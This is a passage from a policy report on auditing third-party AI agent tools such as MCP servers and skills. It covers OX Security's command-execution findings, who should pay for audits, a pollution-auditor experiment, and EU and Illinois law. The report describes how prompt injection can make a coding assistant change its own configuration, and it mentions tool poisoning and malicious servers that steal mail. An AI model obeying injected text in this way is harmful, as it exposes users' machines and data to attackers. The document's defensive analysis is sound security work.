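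If courts or legislators held a lab responsible for harmful tools whether or not it had checked them, the lab would bear more of the harm and have more reason to audit. Liability therefore discourages audits only if the law treats a failed check more harshly than no check at all.

### OX Security's complaint about local servers

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published on 15 April 2026, is a good test case for the premise that findings may implicate the lab's own design. It blames a large group of flaws in other people's products on a decision by Anthropic.

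When a host starts a local MCP server, the two communicate through the server's standard input and output (stdio). The official software kits take the start command from the configuration and pass it to the operating system without checking it. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

This is harmless when the user writes the configuration herself, since she can already run any command on her own computer. It becomes dangerous when a product lets somebody else write it. LangFlow, an open-source AI development tool owned by IBM, had a settings page where a visitor could add a server without logging in, and OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the open internet. Prompt injection can also lead a coding assistant to change its own configuration. Most assistants still require the user to approve the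 change, but the code editor Windsurf was the exception, according to OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*.

OX ran commands on six live platforms with real users, and its disclosures led to at least ten entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical. Several of the affected projects released fixes. These results are strong evidence that the mistake is common and serious.

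The headline numbers are weaker. OX writes that the problem affects 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. It found about 7,000 servers on public addresses, and VentureBeat describes the 200,000 figure as an extrapolation. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, which is probably where the 150 million comes from. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the kit, so the sum may well count some installations twice. Most people who download the kit presumably never let a stranger write their configuration.

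### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat reports that this is the only word Anthropic has explicitly put on the record, and that Anthropic didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment. In a longer reply that is public only through OX, Anthropic wrote "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", as quoted by flyingpenguin. OX also reports that Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking any input they pass to the kit.

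Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic updated its security policy to warn developers to use stdio adapters with caution. OX's researchers said this "didn't fix anything". Rees disagrees with Anthropic on the main question, but he called the warning a meaningful step.

Anthropic has a good technical case. Stdio exists to start programs on the user's machine, so a version that couldn't do this would be useless. Anyone who can edit the configuration already has the authority to run commands there. According to Model Context Protocol's policy, a malicious local server likewise "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". If the kit allowed only a short list of commands, such as the one that starts Python, an attacker could put the harmful code in the Python program instead.

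Other organisations gave OX much the same answer. LangChain told OX that application developers must validate input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. OX's advisory also lists rejections for projects from Amazon and NVIDIA, and for the coding assistants Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These responses are some evidence that Anthropic's position is normal among engineers, but they aren't independent evidence, because each organisation would have had work to do if it had agreed with OX.

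### The case for changing the protocol

OX's best argument is that many separate teams made the same mistake. Carelessness would explain one developer passing a stranger's text to a command, but when a dozen products do it, the kit probably makes the mistake too easy. A change to the official kits could reach every project that installs the update, whereas a warning reaches only the developers who read it.

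According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four changes:

1. The kit would start only servers described in a manifest, a fixed file that lists what may run, and would stop accepting arbitrary commands.
2. The kit would block risky commands by default.
3. A developer would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using a command whose contents can vary.
4. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer with a verified identity.

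OX's own findings are evidence against relying on a list of permitted commands. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, already had such a list and also removed special characters from the input. OX bypassed both protections in one step by using a permitted command to start a forbidden one. flyingpenguin argues this proves that developers can't solve the problem themselves, because Flowise did what Anthropic says developers should do and was still vulnerable. That is a fair point, but a similar list inside Anthropic's kit could have failed in the same way.

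The "dangerous mode" is harder to dismiss because it would leave stdio working and force developers to notice that they were doing something risky. The technical part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* illustrates it as a single extra setting when a program starts a server. But the kit receives a command with no record of who wrote it, so it might have to require the setting from every developer, and developers would soon copy it into every project without thinking. The mode would still take little work to try.

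Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, has made statements that support both sides. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, he called the findings "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". In May he told Muncaster that the flaw "looks more like an application-level input validation failure" than a fault in the protocol. He still thought it was serious, partly because thousands of separate projects now have to fix it correctly, and he expected the mistakes to persist for years.

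Anthropic seems to have the better argument about where the bug is, and OX about where it would be easiest to prevent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has also recognised part of the problem. In one proposal, MCP contributors note that applications with one-click installation can run a server's command without showing it to the user, and they treat this as something for the host to fix.

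### What the dispute says about incentives

Anthropic's behavior is consistent with the incentive argument. An outside company reported that Anthropic's design was at fault, and Anthropic replied that other developers were at fault. But Anthropic had respectable technical reasons for that reply and might have given it even with no money or reputation at stake, so we can't tell from this case whether incentives influenced it.

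OX looked for the flaws and the dispute was about who should act on the results, so this also isn't a case of a lab refusing to look. An Anthropic employee who audited LangFlow would surely have found the open settings page and reported it to LangFlow's maintainers, but would have been less likely to write that Anthropic's own kit was partly to blame. So even if labs audited every tool, there would be some reason to want an outside opinion on faults that involve the protocol or the host. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding assistant, is among the products in OX's list of rejected reports.

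Outside opinions have their own biases. OX announced that its products now detect the pattern it had described, so it benefited from making the problem sound large. The flyingpenguin post uses the dispute to promote Wirken, its author's own security gateway.

Anthropic's reply also makes checks before installation more important. If the protocol won't restrain a malicious local server once it runs, a user who doesn't isolate the server must rely on someone having examined it first.

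### Money for other people's software

AI labs sometimes pay to secure other people's software. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find unknown flaws in widely used software. flyingpenguin describes it as a $100 million initiative and names Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike as participants. OpenAI plans to widen access to its models' cybersecurity abilities through a programme called Daybreak.

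At the hypothetical price of $5,000 per audit, $100 million would pay for 20,000 audits, or two for each of the 10,000 active MCP servers that the project counted in December 2025. Even if much of the $100 million is model access instead of cash, a company that can afford Glasswing can afford to audit its most popular connectors, so cost alone can't explain why it doesn't promise to.

OX made this comparison when it published its report, and called on Anthropic to "apply that same commitment closer to home". The comparison is a little unfair, because a flaw in an operating system or a web browser can affect far more people than a flaw in most MCP servers. But Glasswing also brings Anthropic publicity and shows off its model, and a routine audit of a calendar connector would do neither. This suggests that labs will pay for other people's security when the work is prominent or the danger is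 very large, which doesn't help much with the middle group of tools.

### Cheaper audits from the labs' own models

The labs' own models are making audits cheaper. If c in the example fell from $5,000 to $500, an audit would break even for a lab that bore only 2.5% of the harm. Labs can also run their models at cost, while an outside auditor has to buy access.

Koc and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced the verdict for 99.6% of the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub registry. The system rated its confidence as high in 87.1% of its verdicts. Reviewing the other skills by hand, about 8,700 of them, would take one person nearly five years at an hour each. A frontier lab could hire enough people to do that in a few months.

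Models can be confidently wrong, and human review hasn't become cheaper in the way that models have. In Trend Micro's sweep of MCP servers, people still had to check the findings that remained after two rounds of sorting by models, and most of those findings turned out to be wrong. ClawHub, which isn't run by a frontier lab, bought its verdicts from a lab's model, and an independent auditor could do the same. Cheaper models make it more likely that somebody will check these tools, but they don't determine whether labs or independent auditors will do it.

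### What earlier stores did

Apple reviews every iPhone app and every update before it appears in the App Store, so a large company can routinely review third-party software. Apple has stronger reasons to do this than a lab does, because it takes a commission on many sales and the apps run on its own phones. Developers send Apple the finished program but not the source code, so its review isn't a full audit.

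Stores for assistants and browsers have done worse. Koc and colleagues review research on several of them and conclude that they repeatedly outgrow their safeguards. Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and found that vetting was weak, developers could choose arbitrary names, and permissions were not fully disclosed. Developers could also change the code on their own servers after Amazon had approved a skill. Other researchers showed that an attacker could exploit speech recognition errors to send users to the wrong skill. Iqbal and colleagues examined hundreds of OpenAI's original ChatGPT plugins and raised concerns about privacy and safety, which they attributed to outside developers writing the plugins and the model relying on descriptions in ordinary language.

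This record supports the prediction that labs won't check tools thoroughly, but incentives are only part of the explanation. Access to the code also matters. Apple receives the program that will run on the phone, while Amazon didn't receive the code behind an Alexa skill, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't receive the code behind a remote server. Anthropic's checks on plugins also go further than its checks on connectors, although its general incentives are much the same in both cases. It has a plugin's files, so a useful check takes little effort (in the formula, c is low and d is high).

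Access to the files isn't enough either, as browser extensions show. A browser store can read the extensions it distributes, yet Koc and colleagues cite research which found that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones the store had already vetted. Some stayed available after they were discovered. Near-copies of a known bad extension aren't especially hard to find, so a lack of effort is a more plausible explanation here.

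### When the loss is the lab's own

If the incentive argument is right, labs are likely to be stricter with their own suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The data included names and email addresses of some API customers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, announced wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them.

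This response is much firmer than OpenAI's position on custom apps, which it leaves customers to vet. The harm still fell mainly on customers, whose details the attacker had taken. But OpenAI had chosen the supplier without them, and it had to write to customers and explain. In the formula, OpenAI's share of the loss was high because customers had nobody else to blame.

However, the wider reviews came after the breach, so having more to lose didn't prompt them earlier. A direct relationship with a supplier doesn't prevent incidents either. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for labs, was involved in test incidents at Meta and Google in 2026.

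Suppliers and third-party tools also differ in ways unrelated to who bears the loss. A lab selects its suppliers, signs contracts with them and can demand documents before it shares any data. It has far fewer suppliers than a large directory has tools, and a user may add a custom server the lab has never heard of. A better comparison would be between how a lab checks a tool for its own staff and how it checks the same tool for customers. If a lab has its security team examine a mail connector's code before staff may use it, but lists that connector for customers after an automated scan, then the lab does check harder when the loss is its own. Labs could settle the question by publishing the rules their employees must follow when using third-party tools.

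## How independent auditing could work and who would pay for it

The developer of an email server could already hire a security firm to audit it. The firm would count as an independent auditor, but users would have little reason to trust a good result, because the developer would choose the firm, pay it and decide whether anyone else saw the report. To deserve trust, an auditing system needs rules about who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can inspect, which standard applies, who sees the result, and what happens to a tool that fails.

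### What counts as an audit

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is independent of the labs, but in 2024 it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude shouldn't be called an audit. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the labs' release decisions, and METR hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation.

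Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set a similar bar. They want outsiders to verify what labs claim about safety and security and to evaluate the labs' systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". They count METR's later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at their lowest level. (Several of the co-authors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.)

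Their proposal covers the labs' own systems and practices, but not third-party tools. It also leaves out companies that only build on other people's models. It mentions tools mainly as part of a system's configuration, because connecting a model to a new tool can make an earlier audit result misleading.

An auditor could check a lab's claims about its tool directory, such as Anthropic's statement that it reviews submissions for security. The auditor could draw a sample of listings, ask for the records of each review and test the tools for problems the reviewers missed. The auditor would not examine most of the tools, but a single audit would give users some evidence about the whole directory.

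Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor had to take on trust. They wrote the levels for labs, so the last column below is a rough adaptation to a remote email server.

| Level | Audit of a lab | Rough equivalent for a remote email server |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with access to the model and some internal information; the auditor relies heavily on the lab's word | Tests from outside, plus the developer's answers to questions |
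| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews; the auditor checks that the tested system is the one in use | The auditor reads the code and some logs, and checks that the running program matches the code |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Permanent access to the developer's machines, with an alert for every change |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that could catch deliberate deception | Proof from the hardware of which program is running, plus surprise inspections |

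Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote in January 2026, and they expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. An email server is far simpler than a frontier lab, so an auditor could probably reach the equivalent of AAL-2 in a week or two.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected 233 of these for four changes:

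1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

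The other 240 plants kept the old system. When the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of them too, they found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The gap was even larger for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues write in a summary of the study that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the estimated cost of the work, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

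Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of lower water pollution. The whole reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

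Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator penalized plants. The regulator threatened to close or disconnect plants in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. A plant just over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped to fund the study, reports that the regulator approved the reform's random assignment, fixed fee and repeat measurements in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015.

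### How far the results apply to software

Having developers hire security firms directly creates much the same conflict of interest, because a firm can attract business by being cheap and lenient. A lab could remove that incentive without a new law by giving a special label only to tools whose auditor was chosen at random.

Checking auditors' work might be easier for software than for pollution. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ, but two auditors who examine files with the same hash are looking at the same thing. The organisers could also put a deliberately flawed test server in an auditor's queue and see whether the report mentions the flaw. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever pays for the monitoring randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

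Skill is a bigger problem in software auditing than in pollution auditing. The auditors in Gujarat used a standard procedure to measure known pollutants, and their main failing was misreporting the results. Honest software auditors can still miss a flaw, and changing how they are paid won't fix that. Accuracy bonuses are also harder to design for software because a list of flaws, unlike a numerical pollution reading, has no agreed score. A bonus for each flaw would encourage auditors to report trivial ones.

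Tool developers can also avoid audits more easily than factories can. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat's new system failed to submit an audit each year, even though the state could cut off their water and electricity for not submitting one. A developer who dislikes a lab's conditions can list the tool in an open registry instead, and an attacker can republish a tool under a new name.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee, accept a bribe from the plant and still write a false report. A lab that copied only the central payment might gain very little. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

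### Getting access to remote servers

Independent auditors can inspect the code of a remote server if its developer gives them access. Companies already show confidential documents to financial auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the same safeguards as in those reviews, such as confidentiality agreements with penalties and work on the company's premises. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without adequate justification.

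A lab could reserve its most prominent label for tools whose developers give auditors access. Anthropic's directory terms already let Anthropic test listed software for vulnerabilities, so requiring developers to give an outside auditor similar permission would be a modest step. Some developers would refuse, especially if their code is their main asset. The audit report on such a tool should state that the auditor couldn't examine the code, which would at least help business customers choose between two similar tools.

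An auditor who visits once can't know what the server will run next month. Brundage and colleagues recommend certificates that list the conditions they depend on and lapse when any of them changes. OpenAI's daily comparison of tool definitions could be one way to detect such changes. If it found a new description for `send_email`, the certificate would be suspended until someone had checked the new description.

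If a developer changes a tool's code but not its description, outsiders can't detect the change without something on the developer's machines. One option is hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a record of the program it has loaded, and outsiders compare this record with the hash of the audited version. Brundage and colleagues reserve this for their highest level, which they consider infeasible for frontier labs today. It should be much easier for an email server, because cloud companies already rent out machines that can do this for small programs. If the developer added a line that copied every message to another address, the record would no longer match. Attestation can't reveal a flaw that the auditor missed, and developers would have to update the certificate with every release, so it is probably worth the trouble only for popular tools with access to sensitive data.

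### Payment cards and mobile apps

Payment-card security shows how private companies can create demand for audits. The large card companies jointly run a council that writes a security standard for businesses that handle card data and approves the firms that may assess those businesses. A large retailer normally pays one of these firms for a yearly assessment, while a small shop can usually assess itself with a questionnaire. The retailer still chooses its assessor, so this system has the same conflict of interest as the old one in Gujarat. But businesses take the standard seriously because the banks that process their card payments can fine them or eventually stop serving them.

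The App Defense Alliance, which is part of the Linux Foundation and backed by Google, Meta and Microsoft, is a closer parallel to auditing AI tools. According to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026), eight authorised laboratories test mobile apps against a common standard. One aim is to save developers from paying for a separate certification on each platform.

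The Alliance's first public directory opened on 7 May 2026 with 45 certified apps, a tiny fraction of the apps that people can install. Certification spreads slowly if most developers can do without it, even with three very large backers and a finished standard.

The Alliance has also released a standard for web applications. Most remote MCP servers are web applications, so a laboratory could presumably use this standard to look for ordinary flaws, such as the unsafe database query that *Exposed by Design* describes. The laboratory would need further criteria for tool poisoning and for how a model uses the tool. In May, the Alliance was still developing its assessments for AI applications, so it wasn't yet certifying agent tools as such.

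### Certificates for MCP servers

On 14 September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the fund that holds the protocol, launched what it calls the first official certification for MCP. It certifies that people who build with the protocol understand its architecture, security and implementation, but a certified developer can still publish a server with a serious flaw.

Work on audit criteria has progressed further. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has sorted almost forty threats to MCP systems into twelve categories and proposed defences for each. An auditor could turn this into a checklist, although a server's developer couldn't fix many of the threats alone because they concern the host or the company using the server. *MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS)*, a small open project, aims more directly at certification and defines levels of compliance and the evidence each level requires.

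Once a standard is written, someone still has to approve the auditors, and a directory's operator has to ask for the certificate. None of these three projects yet has independent auditors examine and certify individual servers. The App Defense Alliance looks best placed to start, because it already has laboratories and the backing of large platforms.

### Security companies as auditors

Security companies have begun to rate MCP servers. PointGuard AI has graded 36,500 public servers and concluded that two thirds aren't safe for business use. It is working with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to publish risk ratings for servers and AI models.

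Critics can fairly object that such companies audit to sell products, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the problems they find. The auditors in Gujarat had the opposite bias, because they pleased their clients by finding nothing.

JetStream Security offers customers more than 100 "Verified" server packages (*JetStream Launches Verified MCP Governance Layer for Enterprise AI Agents*, 2026). It scans each one with a proprietary method, repairs the vulnerabilities it finds and signs a record of the results. Customers may well get safer servers this way, but JetStream isn't an independent auditor of the versions it has repaired, and outsiders can't easily check its scanning method.

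Excluding all security companies would be a mistake, because they employ many of the people who can do this work and have found real attacks. Koi Security reported the mail theft by `postmark-mcp`, and Zenity found the cloned skills on skills.sh. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI labs disclose their financial ties, keep audits strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending on any single client for much of their income. These rules would suit security companies that audit tools, too. Tool auditors also shouldn't sell the remedy for the problems they report. Random back-checks would help, since they can expose auditors who exaggerate as well as those who are too lenient.

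### Reports, badges and removal

Different people need different parts of an audit report. The developer needs every technical detail, and the directory's owner needs to know about serious unfixed flaws. Users mainly need to know what the audit covered. The public version should leave out the details of unfixed flaws until the developer has had time to fix them.

Most users will see only a badge, which can make them less careful. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, in which the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less. A user who sees "audited" next to an email server may stop reading its confirmation boxes, even if the auditor examined only the tool descriptions.

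More precise wording on the badge would help a little. "Code of version 1.0.15 examined in March; later versions not examined" is harder to misinterpret than a green tick, though few people will read it. It also makes sense to audit popular tools first. Their users already trust them, so a badge can't add much false confidence, and an audit may find something that needs fixing. A badge on an unknown tool is riskier because people might install a tool they would otherwise have avoided.

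The consequences of a failed audit should depend on why the tool failed. A developer who made an honest mistake should get a deadline to fix it, and the directory could stop new installations if the developer misses the deadline. The directory should remove a malicious tool at once, and the lab should also disconnect it for existing users if it can. Developers should have a chance to correct factual errors in the audit before the result becomes final, because even experienced reviewers sometimes misjudge a tool.

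Only the directory's owner can carry out most of these penalties. An outside auditor can publish a warning, but it can't remove a connector from Claude or a plugin from ChatGPT. If labs ignore the results, independent auditing will probably have as little effect as audits did on the slightly dirty plants in Gujarat. Independent auditing therefore depends on labs acting on the results, even if they never examine a tool themselves.

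### Four ways to pay

**Developers** could pay for their own audits, as factories did in Gujarat and large retailers do for card security. This is easy to start, and a company that sells software to businesses may regard the fee as an ordinary cost. But volunteers maintain many of the tools and give them away for free. A fee of several thousand dollars would drive most of these volunteers, including some careful developers, out of any directory that required it. Brundage and colleagues worry similarly that small AI startups might not launch a product if they had to pay for an audit. A scheme could waive the fee for free tools or, like the card companies, ask less of small developers, but then somebody else would have to cover the cost or users would get less protection.

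Labs could pay outside auditors to check the tools in their own directories. They have the money, and they know which tools their customers use. But a lab that wants a large directory may prefer an auditor who passes nearly everything. Because there are only a few labs, an auditor could also depend on one of them for most of its income. According to Brundage and colleagues, this kind of dependence contributed to the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard.

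A **levy on platforms** would charge every company that runs a directory or a popular host, perhaps in proportion to how often its users call third-party tools. An independent body would then choose which tools to audit and assign the auditors. This is closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. If all the large platforms joined, it would also stop each lab from waiting for another to pay. A voluntary levy might fail because some platforms stayed out, but an agreement is plausible because the labs already jointly fund the foundation that holds the protocol.

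**Public or charitable money** depends least on developers and labs, and it can pay for audits of free tools that nobody else would fund. But donors and governments can change their priorities, and a yearly audit is of limited use if the money runs out after the first year. The central fund in the Gujarat experiment was money the researchers had raised for the study.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main danger | Effect on small developers |
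|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Easy to start | Developer picks a lenient auditor | Many can't afford it |
| Lab | Lab can enforce the result | Auditor depends on a few labs | No fee |
| Levy on platforms | Splits the cost of a shared benefit | Some platforms refuse to join | No fee |
| Public or charity | Independent of the industry | Money may run out | No fee |

Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that covers losses from AI agents would want accurate information about the tools those agents use, so its interests are fairly close to those of users. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers especially promising for audits of labs, but they don't recommend any single funding model because there is so little evidence. For popular tools, a levy with random assignment of auditors looks like the best choice, mainly because it most closely resembles a method that worked in an experiment.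 Charities could pay for audits of free tools that the levy doesn't cover.

### A yearly budget

Tools vastly outnumber auditors, so the cost depends mainly on how many tools a scheme tries to cover. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports more than 177,000 registered MCP tools, but an auditor would examine a whole server at once. In Island's scan, an average server build contained about 14 tools, so 177,000 tools might belong to about 12,500 servers. The MCPZoo collection contains 64,611 distinct servers, though many of them don't run.

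The price of auditing a server is less certain. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit of a frontier AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit takes weeks or months and covers something far more complicated than an email server, so even $300,000 is best treated as an upper limit. The other price below, $5,000, is the invented figure from the earlier example about the labs' incentives. Both columns include a second audit of a random 20% of the servers, as in Gujarat. The number of auditors is based on one week of work per audit and 46 working weeks a year.

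| Servers audited each year | Cost at $5,000 per audit | Cost at $300,000 per audit | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most used | $3 million | $180 million | 13 |
| About 12,500 | $75 million | $4.5 billion | about 330 |
| All 64,611 in MCPZoo | $388 million | $23 billion | about 1,700 |

A week of a specialist's time may well cost more than $5,000. At $10,000, auditing the 500 most used servers would cost $6 million a year, which is 6% of the reported $100 million for Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The servers will also change during the year. If each needed four smaller checks at a quarter of the full price, the yearly total would rise from the $3 million in the table to $5.5 million, or from $6 million to $11 million at the higher price. Three labs could easily afford either total between them.

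Finding 13 auditors shouldn't be hard either. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, but auditing an MCP server is mostly ordinary software security, a much larger profession. Auditing every server each year would need far more people, and they would spend much of their time on abandoned experiments.

Auditing only the 500 most used servers would miss risky tools with few users. A scheme could instead fill 100 of the 500 places by random draw from the rest of the directory, with higher odds for servers that can read mail or run commands. Developers of small tools would then know they might be audited. If the organisers adjusted for the uneven odds, they could also use the results to estimate how many unaudited tools have flaws. Attackers may try to cheat the ranking, but faking installs, the most obvious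 method, would move a malicious tool up the list for an audit.

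## What laws and standards require

A law could decide who audits third-party tools and who pays, so the labs wouldn't have to agree on a levy. None of the AI laws that the EU, Illinois, New York and California have passed does this. Illinois requires independent audits, but of the labs themselves. EU law makes some companies responsible for tools they build into their own products, but mostly lets them check those tools themselves.

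To see who has to do what, suppose a volunteer writes an email server and publishes the code under an open-source licence. A US lab lists the server in its directory. A recruitment firm in Germany installs it on its own computers and connects it to the lab's assistant.

### The EU AI Act and the suppliers of tools

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about third-party tools. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a system (the company legally responsible for it) must make a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

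This rule doesn't require anyone to audit the tool, but a provider could use the agreement to get permission to inspect the supplier's code and machines, which an auditor of a remote server lacks. The supplier could object, because the same article protects trade secrets. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and a standard audit clause in them would save each provider from negotiating its own.

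Volunteers who release a tool under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires of other suppliers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that only free and open-source suppliers are exempt. The Act only encourages them to document their tools (Recital 89).

The German firm's duties depend on how it uses the assistant. If the assistant only arranges meetings, the system isn't high-risk and Article 25(4) doesn't apply. If the assistant reads emailed job applications and ranks the applicants, the system is high-risk. A company that makes a general AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, so the firm would have to show that the whole system, including the email server, meets the Act's security requirements. For hiring systems, the Act lets the provider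 make this assessment without an outside auditor.

The lab would have to help the firm with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The lab would not have to examine the volunteer's server.

If the volunteer had kept the code closed, the firm would need a written agreement with them. The Act requires less of a free tool than of a commercial one that does the same job, but the firm can read open code without anyone's permission. Access to the code only helps if the firm employs somebody who can judge it, and a recruitment firm probably doesn't.

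These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

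### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also imposes duties on labs for their models. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025), these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a lab can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

The code treats access to tools as something that can make the most capable models more dangerous. It also asks labs to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, with exceptions, such as when a lab has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. An evaluator might connect a model to an email tool to find out what the model could do with it. But the evaluator would be testing the model and could use a tool written for the test, so the volunteer's server would be examined no more closely than before.

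### Other EU laws that affect the email server

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software that companies supply commercially. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet most of the other requirements from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of ordinary software assess their own products. The Act can require an outside assessment for certain categories, which include password managers and firewalls but not email servers. A commercial MCP server whose main job is to manage passwords might therefore need an outside assessment.

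The Act doesn't cover the volunteer because they don't supply the server commercially. But a manufacturer that builds open-source code into its product must exercise due diligence over that code. If the lab shipped the email server inside its own desktop application, it would have to check the server, although it could choose how. The lab's duty is less clear if it only lists the server and the user installs it. Its best argument would probably be that the server isn't part of its product.

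The Act also places light duties on "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. The foundation that holds the Model Context Protocol might qualify as a steward of the official software kits, but not of every server that other people build with them. More promisingly, the Act allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes for developers, users or other third parties to attest to the security of open-source software. The volunteer's server could get an independent audit this way if somebody paid for it.

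The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Free software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt. Only individuals can claim, so the German firm couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged private property and the loss or corruption of private data. If the email server secretly copied someone's messages, she might have no claim, because the messages would be neither lost nor corrupted.

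Under the directive, a lab can be liable for a defective component that makes its product defective, if the lab consented to the component being connected to the product. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand. A directory listing arguably goes further, because the lab has reviewed the server and helps the user install it, but courts would have to decide.

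An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives companies more power to check remote servers. Since May 2018, a company that lets someone else process personal data on its behalf has needed a contract that allows the company, or an auditor it appoints, to carry out inspections. The company doesn't have to use that right. If the volunteer hosted the server and the firm's mail passed through it, the firm would probably need such a contract. With the local version, the volunteer never receives the mail and so isn't processing it for anyone, but the firm still has to keep the personal data secure.

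### What an Illinois auditor would examine

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the Illinois law as taking effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

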